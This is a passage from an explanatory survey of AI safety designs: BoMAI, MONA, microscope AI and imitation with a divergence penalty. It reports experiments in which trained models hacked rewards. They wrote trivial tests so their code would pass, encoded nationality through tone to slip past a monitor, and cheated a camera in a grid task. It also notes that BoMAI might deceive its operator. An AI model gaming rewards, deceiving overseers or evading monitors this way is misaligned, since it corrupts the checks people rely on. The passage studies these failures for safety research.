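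They proved that the gap can be very wide in new situations. One hypothesis is that people behave as they do in the records until some unprecedented event, and then do whatever earns the most reward. This fits the records as well as the truth does, so an ideal predictor that favours short descriptions gives it less weight only because its description is longer. If the event and the reward take 20 more bits to describe, the hypothesis gets about a millionth of the weight of the true one. An agent can then switch to the reward-seeking policy with a total divergence of roughly 20 bits, however long it follows that policy and however well the people in the records behaved.

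More data closes this opening extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep happening. Cohen and colleagues note that developers of self-driving cars keep meeting new road conditions despite their enormous datasets.

A quantilizer that chose among whole policies with q = 0.01 would be safer here, since it could raise a one-in-a-million chance to at most one in 10,000. One that worked step by step would lose much of that advantage. The proof concerns an ideal predictor that nobody can build, but Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model, Mixtral, using reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the base model. The trained model exploited the fact that the base model tended not to rule out simple behaviour. They call the result bad but not catastrophic. They suggest using an imitator that asks a person for help whenever it is unsure what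 the person would do. This has good theoretical guarantees, but it too requires more computation than anyone can supply, and frequent requests for help would bring back the delays that people build agents to avoid.

### Working only for the near future

Another approach lets the system maximise a reward, but only over a short period. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an extreme version, BoMAI ("boxed myopic AI"). An operator sits with the computer in a sealed room, gives it a task, and enters rewards for its work. When the operator opens the door, the episode ends and no further reward is possible.

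Suppose BoMAI could persuade the operator to buy it more computers. The computers would arrive next week, after the last reward of this episode, so they would not increase BoMAI's reward. An agent with these incentives gains nothing from power outside the room, even if it knows exactly how to get it.

BoMAI is a modified form of AIXI. In each episode it follows the world model it rates most probable, except that it sometimes lets a human mentor choose the actions so it can learn from them. The proof shows that its rewards eventually reach at least the human level. A second result is that it probably ends up with no incentive to influence events outside the room. This needs an argument because a world model could fit all past rewards perfectly and still be wrong about their source, for example by predicting that rewards depend on events outside the room. BoMAI penalises models for the memory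 they use, and the proof assumes that such mistaken models need more memory because they have to represent more of the world.

That assumption is plausible but unproven. The guarantee also applies only in the long run, and the argument that BoMAI is safe before then is informal. Like AIXI, BoMAI is far too demanding for any computer to run.

Even if someone could run BoMAI, its usefulness would be limited because the operator can reward only what looks good inside the room. The operator can check a program or a mathematical proof there but can't test a drug, so BoMAI would learn to describe drugs that sound convincing, whether or not they work. Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI might deceive the operator, but argue that people could correct such failures by trial and error, for instance by asking it in the next episode for the best argument against its last proposal.

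BoMAI is goal-directed inside the room, but from outside it is an oracle, and the operator leaves with its answers. If an answer is a computer program, the operator can run it, and the proof does not cover what happens after that.

### MONA

A more practical design comes from Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine a short horizon with an overseer's approval. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the two kinds of training favour the action that maximises

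```
ordinary reinforcement learning:  reward now + expected future rewards
MONA:                             reward now + overseer's approval
```

In an interview with the AI safety podcast AXRP (2025), David Lindner, who worked on the method, explains that the reward now mostly measures results, so it is often zero until a task is finished. The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, so long-term planning has to come from the overseer's understanding.

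In the records job, the reward arrives on day eight. Ordinary training passes it back to the decision on day one, so changing the password scores higher, but MONA never passes it back. If the overseer gives starting normally an approval of 9 and sees no point in changing the password, starting normally scores 9 and changing the password scores −1. The overseer only has to see no reason for the password change, and doesn't have to recognise it as dangerous.

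Farquhar and colleagues tested this on "multi-step reward hacking", in which an early action sets up a high reward that the designers wouldn't want to give. They used three small environments and gave ordinary training and MONA the same rewards.

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which its code could pass easily. It received a high reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA received less reward during training but wrote better code.

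In the second experiment, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from its own rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrite. It described an applicant earning $61,468 and spending $61,113 as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio" if Welsh, but very little disposable income if English. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the application, this model's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed. The MONA model also scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

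The third was a grid on which a program had to push one block into a hole in view of a camera. The program could score twice by first pushing a block in front of the camera. In a version with a neural network, the program cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and did the intended task 7.7% of the time. After training with MONA, it cheated 0% of the time and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports these figures from the data DeepMind released.

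The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. In one variation of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model finished the job and the overseer based the approval on the result. Hidden signals of nationality reappeared in the rewrites, because passing that information to the copy now earned more approval. This rules out improving the overseer's judgement by waiting to see the results.

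In the grid experiment, the approval came from a perfect guide to the intended behaviour, which nobody has for real work. Heath replaced it with approval from a program that had learned from examples. The best version never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It had only about 1,500 training steps, against roughly a million in the original, so it had probably learned very little. The result therefore doesn't show whether learned approval would prevent cheating by a well-trained agent, and longer runs would be an easy way to find out.

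MONA also has limits that better approval wouldn't remove. It doesn't prevent cheating in a single step, such as writing code that contains the expected test answers, and an agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. A goal that the model acquired in another part of its training might persist. The agent also can't learn a strategy like Move 37 if the overseer doesn't see its value. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they think developers can still detect and fix most cheating. A company that expects to catch its agent's mistakes would lose ability for little benefit. MONA is therefore most attractive for systems whose mistakes are hard to catch, which are also the systems whose extra ability is most valuable.

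A MONA agent looks only one step ahead and relies on the overseer to judge longer-term consequences. But developers can change this horizon in the training program. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version that counts rewards over the next M steps, and raising M far enough turns it into ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Studying a network instead of running it

Microscope AI avoids choosing actions. The idea is usually credited to Chris Olah, who studies the insides of neural networks. Developers train a network to predict something. Without ever running it to get answers, researchers then examine what it has learned, use that to improve their own understanding, and make the decisions themselves.

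A parcel company might train a network on ten years of deliveries and find that one part of it responds to school holidays near a particular junction. The dispatchers learn something about traffic from this and change the timetable. Nothing in the process chooses an output for its effects, so of all the candidates, microscope AI has the best answer to the first question.

The method depends on interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, and there is some evidence that people can learn from it. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar chess ideas from AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself the game, and turned them into puzzles. Four grandmasters who studied the solutions got better at similar positions. Chess made this easier because a position fits on one board and the program could supply the right move.

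Large language models are much harder to understand. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how a model worked out some of its answers. They found, for example, that it chose a rhyming word before writing the line that ended with it. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and understanding how the model handled even a short prompt took a few hours. By 2026, researchers could identify many of the concepts in a large model and follow some short calculations, but they couldn't read out everything it had learned about a subject.

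Better tools could speed this up, and other AI systems could do much of the reading, though people would then have to trust those systems. Human understanding is the harder limit. Mathematicians can inspect every step of the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026, but they still can't say why the hypothesis is true. Some of the information a network contains about proteins or weather may be just as hard to understand, and people can't use it for a decision due in a minute if it takes them a month to absorb. Microscope AI is therefore not a general substitute for an oracle.

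It also leaves a trained predictor on somebody's computer. The owner has promised not to run it, but anyone with the weights can run it and build the parcel loop around it.

### The candidates side by side

The table includes Scientist AI, as Bengio and colleagues propose it, for comparison.

| Technique | How it chooses | Main cost in ability | Goal-directed by itself? | How it could become a component |
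|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Does what a person would probably do | Stops at roughly human ability | About as much as the people it copies | A scaffold ranks its suggestions |
| Approval-directed agent | Takes the action an overseer would rate highest | Misses actions whose merit the overseer can't see | Only through the overseer's goals | Someone changes the overseer |
| Quantilizer | Picks at random from the best fraction q of trusted actions | Rarely goes beyond what trusted people might do | Partly, and more so as q falls | Someone lowers q or applies it to every step |
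| BoMAI | Maximises reward until the operator leaves | Can't learn from results outside the room, and nobody can run it | Yes, within the room | The operator carries out its plan or runs its program |
| MONA | Maximises immediate reward plus approval | Misses strategies the overseer can't follow | Over one step | Someone lengthens the horizon |
| Microscope AI | Makes no choices | Limited by how fast people can understand it | No | Someone runs the network |
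| Scientist AI | Answers questions, and a guardrail withholds harmful answers | Unknown at large scale | No, if training works as intended | Someone puts the predictor in a loop |
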